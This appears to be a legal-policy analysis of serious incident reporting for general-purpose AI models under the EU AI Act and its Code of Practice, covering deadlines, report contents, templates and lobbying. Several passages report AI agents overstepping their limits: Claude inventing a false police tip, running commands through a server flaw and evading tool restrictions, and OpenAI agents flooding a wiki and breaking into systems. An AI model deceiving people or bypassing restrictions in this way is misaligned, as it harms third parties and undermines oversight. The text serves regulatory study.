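In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI asks employees to come forward with good-faith AI safety concerns that discussion with colleagues has not resolved. It adds that if a decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable advice for most workplace disputes, but in a dispute over whether to report an incident, it could discourage the one person who thinks the company has made a legal mistake.

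### Near misses and the five-year file

A near miss does not require its own report, but a Signatory will need data on it for risk assessments under Measure 2.1 and for any later incident report under Measure 9.2. The Code has no separate rule requiring Signatories to log every near miss, but they could hardly carry out these measures without a log.

A near miss can also trigger a reassessment of a company's safety Framework under Measure 1.3. The company must then examine whether its procedures still suit its models and whether it has been following them.

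Measure 7.6 applies the same idea to the Model Report. If an event seriously weakens the company's argument that the model is safe enough, the company must update the report and carry out a full new risk assessment. The examples of such events again include near misses. Both measures also cover incidents with "similar" models, so if one company's test model escaped, its competitors might have to re-examine their own models.

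Through these updates, the AI Office can learn of a near miss before any serious incident occurs. A Signatory must send the Office the revised document, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of approving it. The weak point is that the company itself decides whether the event undermined its safety argument. In its public framework, OpenAI gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update a Model Report but doesn't mention near misses.

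Under Measure 9.4, Signatories must keep all relevant information they gather for Commitment 9 for at least five years. The period runs from the date of the document or the date of the serious incident, whichever is later. If a company records a near miss in March 2027 that proves to be connected to a death in January 2029, the company must keep the record until at least January 2034.

The rule protects only information that someone has gathered as relevant. It sets no minimum retention period for raw logs, and other EU law, including data protection law, may require a provider to delete some of them. If a provider erases conversations after a month and learns of an incident two months after it happened, it may already have deleted the relevant records. It would then have trouble explaining how it had followed the Code's principle of collecting information in advance.

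### OpenAI's framework for misalignment

Some events worry a company's critics without fitting the definition of a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own material. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the episode did not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

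OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and publicly disclose misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI released six reports with it, on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

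This framework is voluntary and does not replace the duty in Article 55, because it selects events by a different test. It covers a model that misbehaves even if no one is harmed, while the Act requires a report only when one of the listed harms follows. If a model does exactly what a criminal asks and helps cause a death, the provider may have to report it to the AI Office even though the model was not clearly misaligned. A company therefore has to check each event against both tests. The framework may still help with the legal duty if it leads staff to record odd behaviour early, while the evidence exists.

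### The false police tip

A case from Philadelphia shows how far detection can lag behind an event. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had misbehaved on real websites in several ways. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

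Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

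Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

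The tip was almost certainly not a serious incident under the AI Act, since it caused none of the listed harms and the events took place in the United States. It is still a discouraging example for incident detection. The outside sources in Measure 9.1 probably would not have helped, because the police did not know they had received anything unusual and there was no news report to find. The relevant evidence was in Anthropic's own logs, but the company found the tip almost three weeks after it announced the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September. That search may not have included this test, or Anthropic may have passed over it as less serious than a break-in.

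If a similar tip had led police in Europe to arrest an innocent person, the Code's reporting period would probably have started on 28 September, when Anthropic found the record. The company could have reported more than 80 days after the event and still met the deadline. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but the Code sets no time limit for detection. The AI Office would have to argue that Anthropic's monitoring was inadequate under Commitment 9, or that the company had failed to "keep track" of incidents as Article 55 requires, and either would be harder to prove than a missed deadline.

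Anthropic found this case itself and disclosed it when probably no one else would have noticed. If companies expected a penalty for each old incident they uncovered, they would have less reason to search their logs. It would be fairer to judge a company on whether it had suitable monitoring in place when the incident occurred and how quickly it acted once it knew. Anthropic has effectively conceded a weakness in its monitoring by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

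## What a report contains and when it is due

A provider that learns its model played a part in a serious incident has only days to tell the AI Office, and will often have to report before it understands what went wrong. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore lets Signatories report in stages. Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information. Seven belong in the initial report, while the root cause analysis and any patterns found through monitoring may follow later. Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines.

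In a hypothetical cyberattack, criminals break into a Dutch payroll company using an AI agent that runs on a marketed model with systemic risk. The agent copies the bank and salary records of 40,000 people, then encrypts the company's servers. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, and probably also a serious incident under Article 3(49) because it infringes data protection rights on a large scale.

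### The initial report

The provider first gives the incident's start and end dates, or its best estimate of them. It may know from its logs when the agent first connected to the payroll company's network, but not whether the intruders have left.

The report then identifies the harm and the victim or affected group. Because a group is enough, the provider can name the payroll company and describe the employees whose records the criminals took. It doesn't have to list all 40,000 people, which it probably couldn't do.

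The third item is the chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly. Here it would include the criminals opening an account, the instructions that got the agent to cooperate, the theft and the encryption. The first version will be incomplete because part of that chain took place on machines the provider cannot see.

The provider must also identify the model, which under the Code's glossary means the relevant version or versions. A company may run many versions of one model with different tools and safeguards, so the AI Office could not tell from the product's brand name alone whether the agent was running with the usual safeguards.

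For the fifth item, the Signatory describes the evidence of the model's involvement, such as logs of the agent's session or a message from the victim. The Signatory doesn't have to attach the evidence, so an official who wants to read the logs will have to request them.

The company then explains what it has done, or intends to do, in response. For example, it might have closed the criminals' account and plan to retrain the model to refuse similar instructions. The item's wording is a little narrower than that of Article 55, which refers to "possible" corrective measures. A Signatory could read the item strictly and mention only what it has decided to do, but it would be safer to include measures it is still considering, because the opening paragraph of Commitment 9 repeats the phrase "possible corrective measures".

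In the last part of the initial report, the provider sets out what, if anything, it recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do. The provider in the payroll case might suggest that they warn other firms that use the same payroll software, or ask rival developers to look for the same criminals among their customers.

Signatories give all this "to the best of their knowledge" and must state in the report what they don't yet know. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sums up the duty as reporting what is known. Missing facts are therefore no reason to file late. But the first report can also be very thin, because the Code sets no minimum number of items that a company must be able to answer. It requires only that the detail be appropriate to the severity of the incident. A three-line report on the payroll attack would be hard to defend on that test, though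 a short report might be enough if one person spent a night in hospital and recovered fully.

The nine items do not include the date on which the company became aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines depend on that date, so the AI Office cannot tell from the report whether the company filed on time.

### Root cause and patterns

In the root cause analysis, the provider must go beyond the chain of events and explain why the model behaved as it did. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", meaning safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. The provider of the payroll agent might find that the criminals had posed as security consultants testing a client's defences, that the model treated their requests as legitimate, and that an automated monitor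 had flagged the session but nobody looked at it for two days.

The analysis of what caused the incident is the most informative part of a report and the hardest to write quickly. Engineers can usually find the instructions that made the model misbehave, but they have more trouble establishing why training left it open to them. Some analyses will probably stop at a plausible guess.

The remaining item covers patterns in the company's monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, including data on near misses. If the company had blocked six similar attempts in January and February, it would report them here. It may well have records of those attempts on the first day, but it can still leave them out of the initial report. An intermediate report must add further information "as available", so the AI Office should learn of them at most four weeks later, unless the company resolves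 the incident before then, in which case it could hold them back until the final report. This seems a mistake in the Code, because six earlier attempts would suggest that the criminals are working through a list of targets, and the AI Office would want to know that at once.

Signatories must investigate the causes and effects of every serious incident, both for the AI Office and for their own assessments of systemic risk.

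### The four deadlines

The time allowed for the initial report depends on the harm. The right-hand column shows when the report would be due if the provider became aware of its model's involvement on 2 March.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | 4 March |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 | 7 March |
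| Death of a person | 10 | 12 March |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 | 17 March |

Three of these periods match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems, and the Code adds a five-day period for cybersecurity breaches. In the text of Article 73 on ai-act-law.eu, the ten-day period for reporting a death starts when the company becomes aware of the serious incident. Under the Code, it starts when the Signatory becomes aware of its *model's involvement* in the incident. If a developer read about a hospital death in January but learned only in March that the hospital's software used its model, its ten days under the Code would begin in March.

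A Signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion about the cause to report an incident. In the payroll case, the provider may know that its agent was on the network and that the criminals also used ordinary hacking tools, but be unsure which broke the encryption on the salary files. It should still report the incident and explain what it is unsure about.

The payroll attack falls into two rows of the table. It is a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day limit, and an infringement of fundamental rights, which has a 15-day limit. The provider has to meet the five-day limit and can cover both categories in a single initial report.

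The wording works less well when a harm appears late. If the attack had hit a hospital and a patient had died of its effects on 20 March, the ten-day deadline, counted from 2 March, would have passed before the death. The drafters can't have meant a report of the death to be due before it happened. The Code has no explicit rule for this case, but the sensible course is to tell the AI Office about the death promptly and not wait for the next scheduled update.

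All four periods apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The Code doesn't define these circumstances or specify who decides whether they exist and what deadline then applies. An attack that also disabled the provider's own computers might well qualify, but a staff shortage probably wouldn't, because Signatories promise in Commitment 9 to give their reporting processes appropriate resources. Even in exceptional circumstances, a provider would still have to report without undue delay, as the Act requires.

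That standard also matters for companies with no excuse for delay. The Code's periods are outer limits, since each report is due "not later than" a certain day. A Signatory that had a complete account of a serious injury on the third day but didn't report it until the fifteenth would have complied with the Code but arguably not with Article 55. The AI Office would probably not pursue such a case, because the Commission has promised to focus on whether Signatories follow the Code.

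### From 2 March to 9 July

Suppose a security analyst at the provider in the payroll case traces the attack to the company's model on 2 March 2027. The initial report is due by 7 March.

While the incident remains unresolved, the provider must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. The four weeks run from the day the provider files the initial report, even if it files early. If it files on 7 March, updates are due by 4 April and 2 May. Each update corrects previous reports and adds what the provider has since learned about the root cause and earlier near misses.

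The provider resolves the incident on 10 May. The final report must cover all nine items and is due within 60 days, by 9 July. No update is due at the end of May, because the four-weekly reports are only for unresolved incidents. The AI Office could therefore hear nothing for 68 days between the 2 May update and the final report, and might not receive a full explanation of the cause until 129 days after the analyst's discovery.

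If the same agent had attacked a water company and destroyed control equipment that would take a year to replace, the provider would have had two days instead of five to file its initial report, making it due on 4 March. The updates would have moved to 1 April and 29 April. The final report would still have been due on 9 July, because that date depends only on when the incident was resolved.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the Signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company does not have to show that the measures work, and the AI Office does not have to agree that the incident is over. A company could therefore close its file early to avoid sending further updates every four weeks. It could also keep the incident open for a year or more, which would delay the final report but require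 it to keep sending the updates. Most companies will probably want to close the incident so that they can stop writing them.

If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting period, the Code also lets a Signatory include them in the report on the first, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines. If the criminals hit three more payroll companies that week, the AI Office might receive one report on four attacks. Combining reports saves work for both the Signatory and the AI Office, but it also means that the number of reports will understate the number of incidents, perhaps by a lot for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

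### Calendar days or business days

Weekends probably count towards the deadlines for incident reports. Measure 9.3 of the Code gives these deadlines in "days", without specifying calendar or business days. Elsewhere the Code uses "business days", as in the five business days that a Signatory has to send the AI Office an updated Framework or Model Report.

In the payroll case, the deadline falls on Sunday 7 March 2027, two days earlier than if the five days from 2 March were business days. EU legislation generally moves a weekend deadline to the next working day, which would be Monday 8 March. The Code is not legislation and has no such rule, so a careful company would file on Friday 5 March.

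### The Commission's template

The Commission issued its reporting template for general-purpose models as a PDF and a Word file, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The Commission said it wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help providers meet their commitments under the Code.

The fields follow the nine items of Measure 9.2. According to act legal, the provider first gives the start and end dates, the resulting harm and the people who suffered it, the chain of events, and the model. It then describes the available evidence, its response, and its recommendation to the authorities. The last two fields are for the root cause analysis and the patterns from monitoring, so a provider filing an initial report can note there that this information will follow.

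Act legal also remarks that, with reports due in stages, one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template has none. A standard field would make it easier for the AI Office to sort the reports, since it may receive five or six about one incident, possibly from more than one company. Without one, a provider can still write "second intermediate report" at the top of the page, but other providers may mark theirs differently.

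The Commission had already included such a field in its draft form for high-risk systems a few weeks earlier. That form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for an initial report, a follow-up, a final report, and a combined initial and final one, and a space for the reference number that the authority assigns to the incident. It also has separate spaces for the date on which the company detected the incident and the date on which it realised that it had to report, so an official can quickly check whether the company met the deadline. Adding these two dates to the form for general-purpose models would create almost no extra work for companies.

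A provider submits its report through EU SEND. The European Commission says the authorised representative may file it for a company based outside the EU. The same platform takes Frameworks and Model Reports, so the largest developers should already know how to use it before their first serious incident, which will help when the deadline is two days.

### No admission of wrongdoing

Signatories recognise in a recital to the Code that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". According to Act legal, the Commission takes the same position. A provider's lawyers will read a draft report with a future lawsuit in mind. If filing it counted as an admission, they would advise the company to write as little as possible or to decide that the incident was not serious.

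The statement means that the AI Office should not treat a report alone as proof that the company broke the law. It does not give the company immunity or stop the AI Office from relying on the facts in the report. Those facts can be damaging, because the root cause analysis has to describe any failures of the company's safeguards, and Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the payroll agent's provider writes that a monitor flagged the attack and nobody looked at the alert for two days, it has not admitted wrongdoing, but the AI Office has good reason to ask how the company staffs its monitoring.

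The recital is also part of a voluntary code, so it probably wouldn't bind a national court hearing a claim for damages from the payroll company.

Act legal compares the principle to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice. That will depend largely on the first few cases. If the AI Office fines a company mainly on the basis of a frank report, other companies may be less frank in theirs.

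### Providers that have not signed

Under Article 55(1)(c), a provider that has not signed the Code only has to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Recital 115, which covers this duty in the Act's preamble, also calls for reporting "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. Such a provider does not have to cover a fixed list of nine items, send updates every four weeks or submit a final report within 60 days.

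The European Commission expects a company that uses its own measures to explain why they are sufficient, which limits the company's freedom in practice. A company that promised only one report per incident, with no updates, would struggle to show that it was still keeping track of the incident. A company that left out the root cause would have to argue that it was not "relevant information", even when a model had helped to cause a death.

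Providers that have not signed the Code can also use the template. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. For a company such as Meta, which rejected the Code, using the Commission's template would be the simplest way to avoid a dispute over what a report should contain.

Commitment 9 contains no exemption for small and medium-sized firms, although a recital to the Code allows for simplified compliance and mentions that such firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments. A small Signatory should therefore assume that all four deadlines apply to it.

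### Other reports about the same event

A report to the AI Office doesn't replace reports that other EU laws require. A cyberattack may require several, often from different companies. The payroll company lost control of personal data, so under the GDPR it would have to notify the Dutch data protection authority and possibly the employees. If the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers its sector, it would also have to report a significant attack to the national cybersecurity authorities. The model's provider would not have to make either report merely because criminals had used its model.

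Suppose the intruders instead attack the provider itself and copy both the model's weights and a month of customers' conversations. The provider then has a personal data breach of its own to report under the GDPR, and perhaps a cybersecurity incident to report under NIS2. The theft of the weights falls under the Code's five-day category, though it is unclear whether that category covers thefts that cause no listed harm. Software makers may also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act if attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. These reports go to different authorities and have different forms and deadlines.

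For high-risk systems, the EU has tried to limit the duplication. Taylor Wessing (2025) and Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* discuss the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which covers the overlap with NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which financial firms report serious computer failures. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial firms must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights. A bank would have to file one if its high-risk system made a discriminatory loan decision, but the DORA report would be enough if the system merely crashed.

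Article 55 has no equivalent relief. If an agent built on a general-purpose model severely disrupts a bank and causes serious harm to its property, the bank reports to its financial supervisor, and the model's provider must still send a separate report to the AI Office. This makes some sense because the bank can describe the damage, but only the provider can explain what the model did and which safeguards failed. A financial supervisor would also have little use for a root cause analysis of a language model.

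Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, some companies will have to report the same event under both Article 55 and Article 73. For a death, the Code and Article 73 both allow ten days, but the Article 73 period can start earlier, when the company learns of the incident rather than when it learns of its model's role. A company that wants a single procedure can meet both deadlines by counting from the day it first hears of the death.

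## What providers and the AI Office agree between them

A provider may have been in contact with the AI Office for a year or more before it files its first incident report. By then it will probably have signed the Code, submitted a Framework and at least one Model Report, and answered officials' questions in informal talks. These contacts clarify some of what Article 55 leaves vague, but few produce an agreement in the ordinary sense. The AI Office does not countersign a Framework or approve a Model Report.

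| Layer | What it settles about incident reporting | Who sees it | Does it bind the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of the Code | The deadlines and the nine items of information | Everyone, because the Commission publishes the list of Signatories | Only while the provider relies on the Code |
| Framework | Who manages the response and, in outline, how the company handles incidents | The AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary | The provider promises to follow it, but may rewrite it |
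| Model Report | Which events would undermine the case for releasing the model | The AI Office almost in full, the public sometimes in summary | It mostly describes the model, but the provider must keep it current |
| Compliance dialogue | Whatever the two sides raise | The provider and the AI Office | Probably not |
| Signatory Taskforce | Shared readings of the Code | The Signatories and the AI Office; outsiders see short summaries | Unclear |

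The simplest agreement is a form signed by a senior executive, which signals the company's "intent to adhere" to the Code, in the words of the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. All Signatories accept the same text, so signing gives OpenAI and Mistral the same deadline. Companies opt in or out by whole chapter, as xAI did, so a company that accepts the incident commitments also accepts the rules on risk assessment and security.

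### The Framework

A Signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the test for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework. If a Signatory gave notice of a model on 3 May 2027 and planned to release it on 6 September, it would have to approve the Framework by 31 May and share it by 7 June.

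The AI Office would therefore know about the model, and how the company meant to manage its risks, three months before release. This could help with models still being tested, for which the duty to report is disputed. If the model broke out of its test environment in July, the company might argue that Article 55 did not require a report, but officials would at least know that the model existed and could ask about it.

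The required contents of a Framework include incident reporting, which the list does not name, only indirectly. The Framework must describe, at a high level, the company's measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and the glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* counts everything under Commitment 9, which covers serious incident reporting, as mitigation. The Framework must also explain how the company divides responsibility for systemic risk, including for managing the response to serious incidents, so the AI Office should learn which executives are in charge. A company can leave out its internal severity scale, its examples of reportable events and the name of the person who decides whether to file.

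Signatories promise to implement what they write in the Framework. Suppose a company wrote that it would tell the AI Office within a day whenever a model escaped from a test environment. If it then didn't report an escape, it would break a commitment under the Code, even if the escape had harmed nobody. However, the company could remove the promise at its next update, as long as it recorded what it changed and why, and the Framework remained "at least state-of-the-art". A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company not to make the promise.

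A Signatory must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months after release, in addition to any reassessments triggered by incidents or near misses. It has to list each time it failed to follow the Framework since the last assessment and explain why. A missed alert or a late incident report could well belong on that list. The Signatory does not have to send the assessment to the AI Office. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required Signatories to send the Office the part on whether the Framework was adequate within five business days. Under the final text, the Office automatically receives only the Framework and its updates, with a changelog, and has to ask for anything else.

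### The Model Report

The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market. Providers had worried that an earlier deadline would look like a request for permission, so the drafters tied the deadline to release in the second draft. As a result, the AI Office may not receive the report until customers already have the model.

A company can also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the example above, the full report could arrive on 27 September, three weeks after release. This is one of the few Signatory deadlines that depend explicitly on the AI Office's opinion of the company.

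A Signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than an established safe one. A serious incident can require an extra update, which the company should finish within "a reasonable amount of time". The five business days for sending it start only once the company has approved it. The incident report will nearly always reach the AI Office first, and the company can refer to it in the Model Report instead of repeating it.

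The Model Report can also cover events that the incident rules miss. A company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. If the list includes the model reaching the internet from an isolated test, such an escape calls for an update even when no harm follows. The company must also hand over records of particular test runs if they materially help explain a systemic risk. A run in which the model attacked an outside firm would surely qualify. The AI Office should therefore learn of the attack when the model goes on sale, even if the company was right that Article 55 did not cover a model under test. If the company never releases the model, it doesn't have to write a Model Report, and the Office may never hear of the attack.

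Under the Code, a provider may black out parts of a Model Report if its own country's national security laws require it, but it may redact an incident report only where other EU law requires it. If US authorities classified the details of an attack that used an American company's model, the company could not follow both US law and the Code. It could perhaps plead "exceptional circumstances", but the Code accepts those as a reason for a late report, not an incomplete one.

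### Talks behind closed doors

The AI Office also holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The Office began these talks in the year before it could enforce the rules, and said it would continue and, "if anything, intensify" them after 2 August 2026. It may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

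CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, reports that the Office had relied mainly on these dialogues since the previous year. In its answer, the Commission does not disclose how many it has held, which companies took part or whether officials record their conclusions.

Informal talks are useful to a small regulator. An official can learn in an hour how a company's monitoring works, and the company can ask a naive question without a formal file. The talks also carry a risk for both sides. If an official tells a provider that a one-page initial report is enough, the AI Office would look inconsistent if it later complained about such a report. But the remark probably would not bind the Commission, and it would not bind a court. Other providers could not rely on it either, since they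 would probably never hear of it.

The talks depend on companies being willing to share information. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official had described some smaller providers as forthcoming and larger ones as hesitant, even about the summary of training data that the Act requires. The Commission could not yet fine anyone then, so the larger companies may have become more open since August. But they are the most likely to have models with systemic risk, and if they were slow to hand over a document the law plainly requires, they may be even slower to report an incident when it is unclear whether they have to.

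Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says it is hard to predict how the AI Office will use its new powers. It notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights both want strong enforcement of AI rules. Neither body is likely to be satisfied with private conversations for long, particularly if a serious incident becomes public and the provider turns out to have been discussing its procedures with the AI Office for months.

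### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories also meet as a group. According to the European Commission, they set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, so that companies would apply the Code coherently. In principle this helps with the problem of private advice, because the Office can give all Signatories the same answer at once.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to analyse how people use a model after release, as a supplement to pre-release tests. The same analysis could reveal signs of harm that no user has reported.

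Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which are passages in a Framework that could let a company go ahead with a more capable model because its competitors have already deployed potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Measure 4.2 of the Code lets a Signatory proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, and does not mention competitors. The Office was therefore using the meeting to explain how far it would tolerate a practice that the measure does not provide for.

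It is unclear how much weight such a statement carries. Signatories accept in a recital that they must interpret the safety chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". A published guideline clearly counts as guidance, but a remark at a meeting might not, and a company that disliked the remark could argue that it doesn't.

CADE's summary does not attribute any view to a particular company or record whether anyone objected. It does not mention serious incident reporting, although the Taskforce may have taken that up at another meeting. The summary shows which topics were on the agenda in July, but not whether companies such as OpenAI and Google now count days or judge severity in the same way.

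### What remains to be discussed

Even a Signatory that follows the Code closely will have questions about incident reports that the text does not answer.

One question is how severe a harm must be before a provider has to report it, since the thresholds in the Commission's draft guidance do not apply to models. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably ask whether it must report every case in which someone spends a night in hospital after following a chatbot's advice.

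The Code is also loose about how much detail a report needs, so a company could ask the AI Office to look at a mock report before it has to write a real one. This would take little effort and would probably prevent much argument later.

Commitment 9 does not require providers or the AI Office to name a contact person for incidents, though a two-day deadline makes having one important. A provider can upload its report to EU SEND on a Saturday, but it may also want to speak to someone who can warn a power company that evening.

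Providers and the AI Office could also benefit from discussing in advance what counts as "exceptional circumstances", which excuse a late initial report. For example, police might ask a provider to keep an attack secret for a week while they trace the attackers. The provider could argue that this is exceptional, but the AI Office could answer that a confidential report to a regulator would not have alerted the attackers. In most cases, the AI Office's view seems better.

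The duty to inform national authorities is probably the least settled. Article 55 uses the phrase "as appropriate", while the Code uses "as applicable", which could mean that a provider must report to a national authority only when another rule requires it. Neither phrase makes clear where a provider should report if its model contributes to deaths in Spain, Poland and Ireland on the same day. The provider could send the report to authorities in all three countries, or send it to the AI Office and ask officials there to pass it on.

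A company and the AI Office may well have settled some of these points privately, and the largest providers very likely have a named official to call. Both points are inferences from the gaps in the text and the existence of the dialogues. The Commission has confirmed only that it receives information from providers and holds dialogues with them to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. It does not mention a special reporting arrangement with any company when it describes those dialogues.

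The Code provides for some individual treatment, such as the extra 15 business days for a Model Report. The AI Office may also offer small companies support with monitoring after release. The Act has a more formal route in Article 93. If a provider offers to take measures against a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that offer binding by a decision. Such a decision would be much closer to an agreement than anything in the Code, and it could in principle include a promise to report near misses.

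### Who influenced the Code

Much depends on a voluntary text, so it matters who helped write it. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the draft. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises their findings. The companies developing large models had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups, and the 15 American firms invited included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller firms had much less access. In the workshops open to them, they could mostly only vote for questions and comments with emojis on an online platform. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* also quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

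Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and told Kroet that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". A month before the accusation, the independent chairs had written in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) that they tried to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and to share their thinking early.

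Regnier's reply is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for model providers. A better defence would be that the providers had information nobody else had, such as what their logs contain and how fast they can search them, and that the drafters needed it to write workable rules. That justifies asking the companies detailed questions, but not showing them a later version of the text than everyone else saw. That June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a nonprofit with an interest in strict rules for these models.

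Nemitz and Oueslati also explained why the companies had so much leverage. Some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed it, so a company could press for changes by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaign groups were also complaining to the European Ombudsman about two consultancies the Commission had paid to support the drafting. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The other, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) records a milder complaint from people who thought the process inclusive but found it hard to take part because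 of its speed and the technical knowledge it required.

The effect on incident reporting is easier to check than the effect on the Code as a whole, because one set of the companies' requests is public. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by unnamed model providers, is marked "confidential" but appears in the German parliament's lobby register. The second draft had Signatories promise to follow any incident guidance and templates the AI Office issued. The providers wanted to promise only to consider them, because they could not review documents that did not yet exist. The final Commitment 9 contains no promise to follow templates, so a Signatory could ignore the November 2025 reporting template without breaking that commitment, provided it supplied the same information another way.

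The draft required providers to investigate "any suspicion" that their model was involved in an incident, and the providers also asked to limit this to a "reasonable suspicion". The final text has a somewhat similar qualification, since a company must report a link that it suspects "with reasonable likelihood". The providers also wanted to assess their compliance with their own Frameworks once a year instead of every six months, if at all. The final Code requires an assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern.

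In other respects the rules on incidents became stricter after the second draft. That draft had no fixed deadlines and required companies to keep incident records for only 12 months, compared with five years in the final version. Its list of harms for Signatories to focus on covered deaths, injuries, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, but not infringements of fundamental rights. It would also have let companies submit a report they had already made under another law, such as NIS2, instead of a separate one.

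On incident reporting, the charge that the companies watered down the Code is only partly right. They seem to have gained most on how closely the AI Office can follow their internal procedures, and least on how quickly they must tell it about a death. The changes do not prove that lobbying caused the concessions. The companies could still have had privileged access even though some rules became stricter, because the rules might have been tighter still without it.

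## Which incidents of 2026 were reported

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other people's computer systems or made unwanted use of them. OpenAI told the AI Office about the best-known case, a break-in at Hugging Face. By 18 September it had filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, a registry where programmers download software. News outlets disagree about whether it filed one about the incident at a German-language wiki. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have said whether Anthropic reported its model's access to the systems of three outside organisations.

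### The break-in at Hugging Face

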